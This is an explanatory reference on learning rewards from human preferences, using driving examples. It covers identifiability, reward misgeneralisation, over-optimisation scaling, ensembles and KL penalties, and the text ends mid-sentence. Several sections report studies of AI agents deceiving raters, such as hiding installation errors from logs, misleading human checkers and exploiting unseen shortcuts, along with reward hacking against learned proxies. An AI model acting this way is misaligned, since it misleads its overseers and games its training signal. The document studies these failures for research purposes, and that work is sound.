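Even unlimited labels can be consistent with several reward functions, which researchers call partial identifiability. Skalse and colleagues show that, with Bradley–Terry noise, comparing every possible clip determines the reward for everything that can happen in the training environment, but for nothing else. If no child ever runs out from behind a parked van in the simulator, a reward of −1,000 for hitting the child and a reward of +1,000 fit the labels equally well.

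Comparisons of whole trips reveal less about the reward for each step, because they involve only totals. Suppose that passing a cyclist takes two steps, pulling out and going past. Rewards of 0 and 1 for these steps give the same total as 3 and −2, so a planner choosing between whole trips would behave the same way with either pair. But if an engineer used the score at each step to decide when a backup system should take over, the two pairs would lead to different decisions, because the −2 looks like a mistake.

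The ambiguity is often harmless if a developer only wants the best policy for the environment that raters saw. It becomes dangerous when the labels only rank outcomes and those outcomes depend on chance, as in the collision example, or when the developer moves the reward from a simulator to a road where other things can happen. Skalse and colleagues show that combining data sources with different ambiguities leaves fewer possible reward functions. Most of the sources they studied have similar ambiguities, though, so they suggest collecting data from several environments.

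### What raters cannot see

All of this assumes that raters see everything that happened. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study what happens when raters see only part of it. In one example, a software agent has to install two programs, and the rater sees only a log. The agent can hide error messages while installing the second program, so a failed installation with hidden errors leaves the same log as no attempt. If the rater isn't suspicious enough, hiding errors earns the highest learned reward.

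The same problem could arise when raters judge a car's driving from a forward-facing camera. Suppose that waiting to pass a cyclist widely carries a penalty of 1. A close pass carries no penalty unless the cyclist falls, which happens 5% of the time and carries a penalty of 100. The falls happen behind the car, where raters can't see them, and raters put the risk at 0.5%. They prefer the close pass because they estimate its average penalty at 0.5, when it is actually 5. More labels from these raters would increase the learned model's confidence in the wrong choice.

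When a policy looks better by increasing how much raters overestimate it, Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. It doesn't require intent to deceive. A policy can also perform worse in order to avoid being underestimated, which they call overjustification. For example, a car might brake for every pedestrian on the pavement because this shows raters that it has detected them, even though braking endangers the drivers behind. Lang and colleagues prove that if the same events always look the same to raters, and the policy that looks best is not among the truly best ones, then it must show at least one of these faults compared with a truly best policy that looks worse.

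Experiments with language models have found similar effects. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave people 3 to 10 minutes to check each answer. Preference training did not make the models better at the tasks, but it increased the rate at which people approved wrong answers by 24.1% on a reading task and 18.3% on a programming task. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves more generally that if an evaluator's errors follow a pattern that a system can learn, a sufficiently capable system will generalise in undesirable ways.

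*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, November 2026) has the newest results. It found that training three small language models on visible outcomes alone raised their use of a forbidden shortcut in a search task from under 1% to between 99.7 and 100%. The reward came from task success rather than a learned reward model, so leaving the shortcut out of view was enough to cause the problem without any mistaken labels.

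Telling the learner what raters saw and what they believed about the rest helps. In small tests with a simulated rater, this led to the best policy in three of four cases where ordinary learning failed, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of the three to luck. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) gives conditions under which knowing raters' beliefs is enough to remove the ambiguity. It would not be enough in the cyclist example, because the labels reveal only the average penalty for a clean pass and a fall, weighted by the risk that raters assumed. A reward that subtracts 0.5 for every close pass and nothing extra for a fall would fit the labels just as well. A rear-facing camera would let raters see the falls and judge them directly.

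## Why do reward models fail on cases unlike those that were rated?

A reward model can predict almost every label in its test set and still score an unfamiliar case in a way its raters would reject. This failure, called reward misgeneralisation, happens under distribution shift, when developers use a model on cases unlike those it learned from. It can happen even when the raters made no mistakes, as in the earlier example of clips in which the oncoming lane was always empty.

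A policy can also fail when its reward is right. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform game that gives a reward only for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers then placed it at random, the agent usually ran past it to the right-hand end, still dodging obstacles competently. It had learned to run right instead of to reach the coin. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, and placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced it. Even a perfect reward model therefore wouldn't guarantee a safe car. In reward misgeneralisation, the reward model itself is wrong, and the policy may do exactly what that model favours.

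### When slow passes are also wide

Suppose raters care only about how much room a driver gives a cyclist, but every pass in the clips is either slow and wide or fast and close. Raters choose the slow, wide pass 88% of the time. The table shows three rewards that fit these labels and the share of choices each one predicts for the slower pass.

| What the model rewards | Slow and wide against fast and close (rated) | Slow and close against fast and wide (never rated) |
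|---|---|---|
| Clearance | 88% | 12% |
| Slowness | 88% | 88% |
| Both equally | 88% | 50% |

A million more clips of the same two kinds wouldn't distinguish between these rewards, because they disagree only about a pair that nobody rated. A car trained on the second reward could pass slowly with its mirror almost touching the cyclist's elbow and still score as well as a car that moved over.

The labels don't distinguish between these rewards, so details of the training determine which one the model learns. For example, a simple model might give speed and clearance one weight each, and developers might penalise the squares of the weights. If fast and slow passes differ by 20 kilometres per hour, and wide and close ones by 1 metre, over 99% of the reward gap comes from speed in the fit with the smallest penalty. If the developers record clearance in centimetres instead, 96% of the gap comes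 from clearance. (Each contribution is proportional to the square of the difference, so the ratio of speed to clearance is 400 to 1 in the first case and 400 to 10,000 in the second.) Developers usually rescale their inputs to avoid this. That would lead to the even split in the last row, but the labels don't favour that split either.

In a neural network, the same choice is harder to inspect. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) warns that a language reward model may treat a feature as a cause of the reward because the feature is easy to extract and coincides with the training labels. Slowness is probably the easier rule to learn, because a car's own speed is a single number in its log, whereas a network has to estimate the clearance from images.

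### High accuracy and poor behaviour

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) produced this failure in three simulated tasks. A robot arm had to reach a target, feed a patient with a spoon, or scratch an itch on a patient's arm. Each simulator had a known true reward, which the team used to label pairs of trajectories. They fitted a reward model to 52,326 of these labels, trained a policy on that model and measured how often the policy succeeded.

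| Task | Held-out accuracy of the reward model | Success when trained on the learned reward | Success when trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The learned rewards scored these poor policies higher than the good ones, so the error was in the rewards and not in the reinforcement learning. In the feeding task, the reward model gave 277 points to the policy trained on the learned reward and 124 to the policy trained on the true reward.

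Most of the rated feeding trajectories approached the mouth from the front. The reward model learned to give more points for a lower value of the spoon's position minus the mouth's position, instead of for a shorter distance between them. The two rules give the same result until the spoon reaches the mouth. After that, the difference becomes negative and the learned reward keeps rising, so the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the patient's head.

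In the reaching task, the model's inputs included joint angles and joint speeds that had no effect on the true reward. In the rated data, trajectories with faster joints tended to be slightly better. The trained arm folded up and spun far faster than in any rated trajectory. Performance improved almost linearly as the team removed the irrelevant inputs. Removing them didn't help in the feeding task, because the model had misused an input that it needed.

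More labels and larger networks didn't reliably help. In the scratching task, neither fixed the problem, even with perfect labels and no irrelevant inputs. An extra input directly showing whether the robot had just scratched the itch did help, but this meant an engineer had to supply the concept that the labels were supposed to teach. In tests with noisy labels, a reward model with 99.5% accuracy on held-back data led to worse behaviour than one with 98.5% accuracy that had learned from fewer labels. By a standard measure of distance between reward functions, noise brought the learned reward closer to the true one on the rated trajectories, but moved it further away on those the trained policy produced.

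The 52,326 labels also probably covered far fewer situations than their total suggests, since 52,326 is exactly the number of pairs that 324 trajectories can form. A driving dataset could likewise contain tens of thousands of comparisons drawn from a few hundred scenes.

Reward models may need to observe more than policies do. When Tien and colleagues hid the food from the reward model, the robot's success rate in feeding fell from 97% to 4%, because it brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without observing the food. It could learn to hold the spoon level because the reward fell whenever food dropped.

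These results come from small networks that started with no prior knowledge and learned from a fixed set of labels. Later work has mostly tried to give the learner a different kind of information. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) has raters add a reason to each choice, and reports that this significantly reduces reliance on irrelevant features. In the cyclist example, the reason "it left more room" would show why the rater made that choice, which the comparison alone does not, provided that raters can report their real reasons.

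*GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) uses a language model to guess the likely intention behind a person's demonstrations by comparing them with other behaviour. If someone keeps a coffee cup away from a laptop, a robot may learn to avoid laptops, when the person meant to keep liquids away from electronics. When the robot later meets an unfamiliar object, the language model matches it to a familiar one that plays the same role, or marks it as irrelevant. Across four simulated tasks with more than 50 new objects, this worked better than matching objects by appearance or name. The method also makes safety depend on one judgement by a language model. If a car's system marked a person on a mobility scooter as irrelevant, a well-learned reward for giving cyclists room would not protect that person.

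### A reward that works for only one policy

Developers usually train the policy and the reward model together, so a good final policy may not prove that the reward model is good. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) tests the finished reward model separately by freezing it and using it to train new policies from scratch.

One test used HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. The team varied how long the first policy trained, for example from 1 million to 8 million steps, and kept the number of comparisons the same. Longer training made the first policy better but made the new policies worse. In the team's explanation, a well-trained policy produces mostly good clips, so the reward model is trained on few comparisons involving bad or mediocre running and gives poor guidance to a policy that is just starting to learn.

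The second test was a small world with two rooms, where a policy earned reward for staying in the inner one. The first policy rarely entered the outer room, so the labels contained almost no information about it, and the reward model sometimes gave high scores to places there. Some new policies did much better than the first, but almost as many did much worse, earning close to nothing. Averaging five reward models fixed this because their accidental high scores were in different places. Averaging barely affected the first policy, so a developer who watched only that policy would have had no reason to average.

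The effect of extra practice did not appear in the two-room world, and McKinney and colleagues caution that both settings are simple. Still, a carmaker that kept its reward model and replaced its planner would create much the same conditions as the experiment. Recorded driving is mostly competent, so labels on it contain little information about the clumsy manoeuvres a planner makes while it is still learning. Waymo rates some worse paths alongside a good one, which should help, at least for the kinds of bad path its generator proposes.

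### From one set of human preferences to another

A larger test is possible with language models because several organisations have published preference data on similar questions. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, used three datasets about helpful answers and three about harmless ones. They trained reward models on one dataset and tested them on the others in the same group without further training.

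The study concerns weak-to-strong learning, in which a small model supervises a larger one. The small model, or teacher, learned from the original preference labels in half of the training data, then labelled the other half. The larger model, or student, learned only from the teacher's labels. Researchers use this setup to simulate a future in which people supervise systems more capable than themselves.

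The first measure is the student's accuracy minus its teacher's, in percentage points, on the familiar dataset. The second is the same difference on an unfamiliar dataset. The third, the net transfer score, is the gain on the unfamiliar dataset minus any loss on the familiar one. The subtraction matters because one published method, SEAM, gained 10 points on an unfamiliar dataset but lost nearly 16 on the one it was trained on.

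The table shows the student's advantage over its teacher, in percentage points, for a Llama model trained on a dataset called UltraFeedback.

| Test data | Ordinary training | With the proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (familiar) | +1.7 | +2.3 |
| HelpSteer3 | +5.8 | +6.0 |
| Anthropic Helpful | +0.6 | +4.4 |

With ordinary training, the gain on familiar data is a poor guide to the gains on other data, which range from almost nothing to more than three times the gain on familiar data. In one case, a student that had clearly beaten its teacher on the familiar data did slightly worse than the teacher on another dataset. The paper's title makes the failure sound more general than it was, since students with ordinary training beat their teachers in 22 of the 24 tests on unfamiliar data.

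The proposed remedy, ANCHOR, keeps a frozen copy of the large model from before this training and penalises the student when its internal representation of an answer moves too far from the copy's. The idea is that the original model already has features useful for judging answers in general, and that training on one dataset distorts them. ANCHOR gave the best or joint best result in 41 of 60 comparisons and added about 14% to training time in a typical run. It didn't always work. A Qwen model trained on HelpSteer3 gained 0.3 points on that dataset but did 2.6 points worse than its teacher on Anthropic Helpful, and changing the strength or position of the penalty didn't fix this.

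Better labels wouldn't have fixed most of the problem. On unfamiliar data, student models with ordinary training scored on average 6.4 points below the best result for a model of their size. Le and colleagues attribute only about 1.2 of those points to the weak teacher. The other 5.2 remained even when the large model learned from the original labels.

Some of that shortfall may come from differences in what raters wanted rather than from misgeneralisation. The datasets differ in their questions, in the style of the answers and in what raters were asked to value. A model that has correctly learned what one group of raters wants will be less accurate on labels from a group that wants something else. The study can't separate these causes, and a carmaker that moved a reward model from one country to another would have the same difficulty. If the model's scores disagreed with local raters, the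 model might have generalised badly to the new roads, or the raters might have different standards.

### Do pretraining and broader data help?

Current systems should handle cases unlike those that were rated better than the small networks of 2022 did, mainly because they are pretrained. A model that has learned from huge numbers of images can tell a cyclist from a lamp post, so the labels only have to teach it which objects matter. Data from many settings should also help, because each new setting may break a misleading coincidence, such as slow passes always being wide.

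Robotics researchers have tested both ideas. In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) started with a vision-language model and trained it on over a million trajectories, using data from 21 kinds of robot. Software generated the comparisons, for example by pairing a successful attempt with a failed one. They tested the reward model on 976 new trajectories from three institutions, some from types of robot absent from the training data. They measured how well its scores rose during successful videos and how well they ranked failed, partly successful and successful attempts, both on scales from −1 to 1.

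| Version of the reward model | Follows progress in successful videos | Ranks good and bad attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on progress in successful attempts | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| Comparisons added | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Failed attempts added as well | 0.94 | 0.64 |
| Full data, but no pretrained model | 0.51 | 0.01 |

The last row supports the case for pretraining, though the network without it was also about an eighth of the size. Comparisons and failed attempts together doubled the ranking score. They hardly changed the first column, so a developer who tested only on successful videos would have seen no benefit. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026), a survey, explains that such tests can't distinguish a model that recognises progress from one that tracks elapsed time.

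Even the best version is some way from what a safety-critical system would need. A ranking score of 0.64 means the model puts about 82% of pairs in the right order, ignoring ties. That was accurate enough to be useful for training a robot arm, which used the model's scores to improve its success rate on one task from 20% to 85% in under 45 minutes.

Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) show in *RoboReward* how testing on familiar data can mislead. Their reward models take video of a robot and score its progress from 1 to 5. They trained one version on real successes and failures from a single type of robot, plus successful attempts from many other types. A second version also learned from artificial failures, made by cutting successful videos short or pairing them with the wrong instruction. On the robot type with real failures, the first version had a slightly lower average error than the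 second (0.80 versus 0.81), but over the whole test its error was much higher (1.45 versus 0.85).

Breadth didn't make performance consistent. The best model in the study had an average error of 0.67 overall but 1.39 on one two-armed robot. General-purpose models from 2025 were just as uneven. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, had an error of 0.40 on one group of tests and 1.49 on another. Newer models may have smaller errors, but developers still couldn't tell from an average over many robots how well a model scores their own.

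The same paper also has evidence against the most pessimistic reading of Tien and colleagues. Across three simulated tasks, reward models with lower error on held-out data led to better policies, with a correlation of 0.83. The two findings are compatible because Lee and colleagues compared models with a wide range of errors, from an untrained model to versions from various stages of training, while nearly all the models in the earlier study were above 90% accuracy. Held-out accuracy is useful for identifying a bad reward model, but much less useful for choosing between models that all score highly.

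Comparable tests for driving are scarce, and the closest one doesn't involve human preferences. *DriveReward* trained a reward model on recorded real driving, using labels from rules and a vision-language model, and then used it to train a policy in a simulated environment that the reward model had never seen. The policy's driving score rose from 40.2 to 51.4. A policy trained on the rules themselves scored 55.0, so the learned reward delivered about three-quarters of the benefit. That is encouraging, but even on familiar data, the reward model correctly judged whether a path would cause a collision only 81% of the time. Both policies also drove much less comfortably than before, with comfort scores of 19 and 15, down from 43.

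*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) reports that a reward learned from preferences about one racing track also trained a fast driver on another, but a racing game lacks the cyclists found in real traffic. It seems fair to call preference learning for driving an emerging research programme, not a replacement for closed-loop validation, as *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* does. Nobody has yet published a driving equivalent of Le and colleagues' work on chatbots. Such a study would fit a reward to one group's judgements of real traffic and check it against judgements from another city.

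Language reward models are pretrained on enormous amounts of text, yet they still tend to learn shortcuts such as rewarding an answer for its length or style, a problem that *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) aims to fix. Pretraining gives a model the concepts it needs to represent the raters' values, but also many irrelevant ones, so the model still has to learn from the labels which concepts matter.

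### Rare cases and average error

All these averages can hide the cases that matter most. Suppose one overtaking decision in 10,000 is dangerous because a lorry is approaching beyond the crest of a hill. A mistake in an ordinary case causes 1 unit of harm, such as a short delay, and a mistake in a dangerous case causes 100,000. One reward model has learned from many ordinary clips but none with a hidden lorry, and it gets every dangerous case wrong. Another has learned from fewer ordinary clips and some dangerous ones. The table shows what would happen over a million decisions, using invented error rates.

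| | No dangerous cases in training | Some dangerous cases in training |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes in 999,900 ordinary cases | 19,998 | 49,995 |
| Mistakes in 100 dangerous cases | 100 | 1 |
| Accuracy | 98% | 95% |
| Total harm | 10,019,998 | 149,995 |

The more accurate model makes fewer than half as many mistakes but causes 67 times as much harm, almost all of it from 0.5% of its mistakes. The less accurate model is safer whenever a dangerous mistake is worse than about 300 ordinary ones, so that conclusion doesn't depend on the exact figure of 100,000.

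Ordinary testing would probably miss the difference. A random test set of 1,770 labels, the size Tien and colleagues used, would have an 84% chance of containing no dangerous cases. A developer would need about 30,000 random labels to be 95% sure of including one. To show with the same confidence that the model fails in fewer than 1% of dangerous cases, the developer would have to test it on about 300 of them without a single mistake, which would require roughly 3 million random labels. Liu and Feng's estimate of one fatal event per 100 million miles suggests that driving would require far more.

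Distribution shift adds to the problem because dangerous cases may be more common in use than in the labelled data. If a car company expands from flat suburbs to hilly country, hidden lorries might appear in one decision in 1,000 instead of one in 10,000. The first model's accuracy would fall only from 98.0% to 97.9%, but the harm it causes would rise almost tenfold. Training a policy to score highly on the reward model can cause a similar shift by itself.

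Developers can make rare cases count for more in training. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) cites Sagawa and colleagues' 2019 finding that models trained to minimise average error rely on shortcuts and fail on small groups of cases where the shortcuts don't hold. To fix this, they divided the data into groups and trained on the group with the highest loss. For overtaking, 100 labels for cases with hidden lorries could then influence the model as much as a million others. But someone first has to recognise hidden lorries as a group and collect labels for it, because weighting can't help with a hazard that has no labels.

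*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) supports this in theory by deriving a limit on how much error in the reward can matter once a policy is in use. The limit depends on the reward model's training error and on how far the policy's behaviour differs from the behaviour that raters saw. More labels of the same kind can lower only the training error. To reduce the mismatch, developers have to collect labels on the situations that the policy will produce, though the theory doesn't establish how many they need. In driving, they would deliberately ask raters about crests and hidden lorries instead of waiting for these to turn up in the logs.

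## What happens when a system is trained to score highly on a learned reward?

A path can get a high score from a reward model because it is good or because the model overrates it. Training a policy on the score, or picking the best of many candidates, favours both kinds of path. These errors matter more as the system searches harder for high scores.

### Picking the best of many

In an example with invented numbers, a planner proposes paths whose true quality has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The reward model's score is the true quality plus a random error, also with a standard deviation of 1, and the car takes the path with the highest score. Now suppose one path in 1,000 swings into the lane of a hidden lorry. Its true quality is −10, but the model scores it 8 because no rater ever saw a lorry there.

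| Candidates | Score of the pick, random errors only | True quality, random errors only | Score of the pick, with the lorry path | True quality, with the lorry path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 4.0 | 0.7 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 6.7 | −5.5 |

If the only errors are random, half of the winning score is error, so the score overstates quality by more as the search widens, but the search still finds better paths. When lorry paths are also possible, true quality peaks at about 25 candidates and then collapses. A lorry path appears in 1% of sets of ten candidates and 63% of sets of 1,000, and it almost always wins when it appears. The score rises throughout, so a developer who watched only the score would see steady improvement.

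### Better, then worse

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this pattern in language models. Using human judges would have required too many labels, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of these labels. They then optimised answers for a smaller model's score, called the proxy reward, and used the gold model to check whether the answers were really improving.

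The proxy reward kept rising, while the gold reward rose, peaked and fell. Two formulas describe the gold reward, where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the original one:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The coefficients differ between the two methods. Roughly, $\alpha$ reflects how fast the gold reward rises at first and $\beta$ how strongly over-optimisation reduces it. For best-of-$n$, the gold reward peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and the gain is gone at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the gain is gone at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak. The team found both formulas by trial and error, but they chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$.

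Larger reward models and more labels gave higher gold rewards and less over-optimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, though, reward models did barely better than chance. Increasing the policy from 1.2 to 6 billion parameters barely changed the point at which the gold reward peaked. Gao and colleagues warn that these patterns may not hold once policies are capable enough to manipulate the reward model deliberately.

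A KL penalty, the usual safeguard, made the gold reward level off earlier but did not raise it at any given divergence. The penalty therefore had the same effect as stopping training early, although the team says this may depend on the training settings. Stopping early helps only if someone knows when the gold reward peaks, and the proxy reward doesn't show this. For a car, finding the peak would require new judgements of how the trained policy drives.

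Fresh labels should help more, because each new reward model learns from the policy's recent behaviour. If training covers a total distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages, with a new reward model for each, the formula for reinforcement learning implies an extra gold reward of $\beta d \log k$. At the distance where a single run would peak, three stages would roughly double the gain. Gao and colleagues derived this result but didn't measure it. They assumed that the coefficients stay the same from stage to stage and that the distances add up, and the formula must fail for very short stages. The experimental evidence is weaker. It includes an early experiment in which labels collected during training stopped a policy from playing endless rallies in Pong.

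The rise and fall itself is well supported, at least for text. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reproduced it with another family of models. In experiments like these, though, the gold model is correct by definition. Real raters can be wrong about what they want or what they have seen, and the curves don't include this additional error.

### Asking several reward models

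Developers can also train several reward models and distrust scores on which the models disagree. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues trained five models on the same labels from different random starting points. They compared three ways of combining the scores: using the average, using the lowest, and subtracting a penalty for disagreement from the average. The last two are pessimistic because they give lower scores to answers whose quality is uncertain. In some experiments, the team flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human raters.

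In best-of-$n$ selection with up to 12,500 candidates, all three methods improved the final gold reward over a single model by about 30% with clean labels and by up to about 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, averaging still led to over-optimisation, while the pessimistic methods showed none. In reinforcement learning, pessimism reduced over-optimisation but didn't eliminate it. Adding a small KL penalty (weight 0.01) eliminated it without noticeably lowering performance. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which did noticeably lower performance. KL penalties therefore seem more useful with pessimistic scoring than alone.

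An ensemble can be cheap. *Scalable Ensembling* found that one network with three output layers performed about as well as three separate networks.

Taking the lowest score works less well when the reward models make the same mistakes, as models trained on the same data tend to do. Suppose each of five models has a 10% chance of overrating the path into the lorry's lane. If their errors are independent, all five will overrate it only once in 100,000 times, so the lowest score will almost never be too high. But if all five learned from clips without a lorry, they may all overrate the path, and the lowest score will then be as misleading as the average.

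In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) found that, for language models, reward-model ensembles whose members differed from pretraining onwards did better than those whose members differed only in later fine-tuning. Some reward hacking survived in both because every member had similar errors. Consistent with this finding, *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that as an ensemble with a shared bias grows, the policy trained on it approaches the one that suits the biased average.

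Pessimism can make a car less safe. An emergency swerve onto the verge is rare in the labels, so the reward models may well score it very differently from one another, and a pessimistic score would penalise it even when it is the only way to avoid a crash. The language-model results measure average quality, so they can't show how often this would matter.

### What more labels can buy

If over-optimisation comes from errors in the reward model, more labels should allow harder optimisation. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, studied how much harder. In their September 2026 paper, $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence that the developer permits. They prove that the average gain in true reward can't exceed

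$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the true reward and $p$ is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The gain therefore grows roughly as the square root of $K$ or $\log M$, whichever is smaller.

The proof treats the rewards of different responses as independent draws from a bell curve. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, and the data can't distinguish the rest from average. The labels can therefore identify, at most, the best of $2pM$ relevant responses, and the maximum of that many draws grows only as the square root of the logarithm of their number. The team also constructs sets of comparisons, with clean or noisy labels, that achieve growth of the same form.

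They tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Each proxy chose among up to 8,192 responses per prompt on 128 new prompts. They varied the number of responses and recorded the highest average gold reward each proxy reached. The table shows how well four curves fit the results for the smallest proxy with clean labels. The last column assumes that the gain is strictly proportional to the function given.

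| Gain grows with | Fit ($R^2$) | Comparisons needed to double the gain from 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $\sqrt{\log M}$ | 0.992 | 1 trillion |
| $\log M$ | 0.990 | 1 million |
| $\sqrt{M}$ | 0.803 | 4,000 |
| $M$ | 0.571 | 2,000 |

The trillion comes from doubling $\sqrt{\log M}$, which requires quadrupling $\log M$ and so raises $M$ from 1,000 to $1{,}000^4 = 10^{12}$. This figure is not a reliable forecast, because the fitted curves include a free starting level, so the measured gains need not be proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$. The experiments firmly support slow growth but don't settle the exact curve. The preferred formula's $R^2$ ranged from 0.947 to 0.992 across all ten settings, but the plain logarithm fits nearly as well, and slightly better for the smallest proxy with noisy labels.

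If the formula is right, it also limits how hard developers should optimise. The permitted KL divergence should grow in step with $\log M$, so ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 more nats, the natural unit of KL divergence. Optimising further mostly risks exploiting errors in the learned reward.

The ceiling is less restrictive for driving because two of the proof's assumptions need not hold there. The proof assumes that a judgement about one response reveals nothing about others, but a good reward model can use a judgement about one close pass to assess similar passes. The proof also assumes that developers choose the pairs in advance, without knowing anything about the rewards, but a car developer could ask raters about whatever the policy has started to do. Aouad and colleagues haven't tested the law with human labels or with a policy trained by reinforcement learning.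 Collecting more labels of the same kind would probably do little to help a carmaker.

### A small average error can hide a large one

A reward model with a small average error on its training data can still produce a very bad policy. Suppose a car behind a cyclist on a blind bend can wait or overtake. The true rewards are 0 for waiting and −10 for overtaking. Drivers in the training data overtake 0.1% of the time, and the reward model scores waiting correctly but gives overtaking +1. Its error on overtaking is 11, but its average error on the training data is only 0.011. A policy that maximises the learned reward overtakes every time.

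In general, if an action makes up a share $q$ of the training data, a reward model with an average error of $\varepsilon$ can be wrong by as much as $\varepsilon/q$ about that action. So however small an average error the developer demands, a rare enough action can be overrated enough to get the highest learned reward. Distribution shift can expose such errors by accident, but training on the learned reward moves the policy towards the overrated action. The argument assumes only that the system can do something rare in the rated data. It doesn't rely on bell curves or independent errors, so it applies directly to a car or a hospital.

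Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy reward unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. They show that simplifying the true reward by leaving out terms or ignoring fine distinctions usually produces a hackable proxy.

A KL penalty helps in the blind-bend case if it is strong enough. Under the objective from the start of this reference, training with a penalty weight of 1 raises the share of overtakes from 0.1% to only 0.27%. With a weight of 0.2 the share rises to 13%, and with 0.1 to 96%. A larger error in the reward model requires a stronger penalty. If the model gave overtaking +10 instead of +1, the share would reach 96% even with a weight of 1.

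KL divergence is also a poor measure of danger. If a policy's crash rate rises from one in a million encounters to one in 1,000 and nothing else changes, its KL divergence from the original policy is only about 0.006 nats per encounter. Picking the better of two random candidates produces a divergence about 30 times as large. A KL limit that looks strict can therefore permit a thousandfold increase in crashes.

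### Errors with no ceiling

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study what happens when a reward model's errors can be enormous in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They write the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error, and call the error heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve.

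Suppose that under the original policy, the chance of an error above $t$ is $1/t^2$, which is heavy-tailed. A new policy behaves the same way, except that with probability $10/t$ it chooses outputs with such errors, which adds at least 10 to its average score. With $t$ at 1,000, the policy changes its behaviour 1% of the time, and its KL divergence from the original is about 0.08 nats. With $t$ at a million, the divergence is about 0.00015 nats for the same increase in score. If the chance of an error above $t$ were $e^{-t}$ instead, the divergence would stay close to 10 nats. A KL penalty therefore discourages this change when errors are light-tailed, but hardly at all when they are heavy-tailed.

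According to the theorem, if errors in the learned reward are heavy-tailed, some policies have an arbitrarily high proxy reward and almost no KL divergence from the original policy. If the true reward is light-tailed, these policies are hardly any better than the original. The authors don't claim that training will find them. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, relaxing the KL penalty lets the true reward grow without limit, but the authors think real errors probably aren't independent.

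They looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open language reward models. One model's scores looked light-tailed. The other's also looked light-tailed on ordinary generated text, but were ambiguous on random text. A search for extreme inputs found little that a policy could exploit. A policy that used the best one 1% of the time would have diverged from the original policy by 13 nats and gained only about 0.02 in reward. On this evidence, heavy tails don't explain the over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues measured.

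Part of this result doesn't apply easily to driving. The version for policies assumes that each action has only one possible result and that the reward depends only on the final state, as when a language model adds words to a text. A driver can't control the outcome that precisely, because other people react. But the mathematics applies just as well to harm, which may be heavy-tailed if a few disasters cause much of it. A small KL divergence would then put no useful limit on the harm.

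Kwa and colleagues point out that bounding the reward removes heavy-tailed errors, and a driving developer can easily set such bounds. Bounding doesn't prevent ordinary over-optimisation, which occurs in the blind-bend example even though both scores are modest. A LessWrong post, *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, suggests limiting how much more likely any single action can become. If that limit were a factor of ten, the car on the blind bend could overtake in at most about 1% of encounters, however badly the model overrated overtaking. The limit would also apply to a rare action that was right.

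### Could a fixed objective lead to catastrophe?

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, consider much more capable systems. They compare a policy that uses no information about the world or people's wishes with a very capable agent that maximises an arbitrary reward. Under their conditions, the uninformed policy is useless but harmless, like a robot that falls over and lies there, while the capable agent rearranges the world to suit its reward, with terrible results. They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold set between the performance levels of these two.

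Their main theorem gives the minimum information about the true reward that a proxy must contain for a highly capable agent to stay above the threshold:

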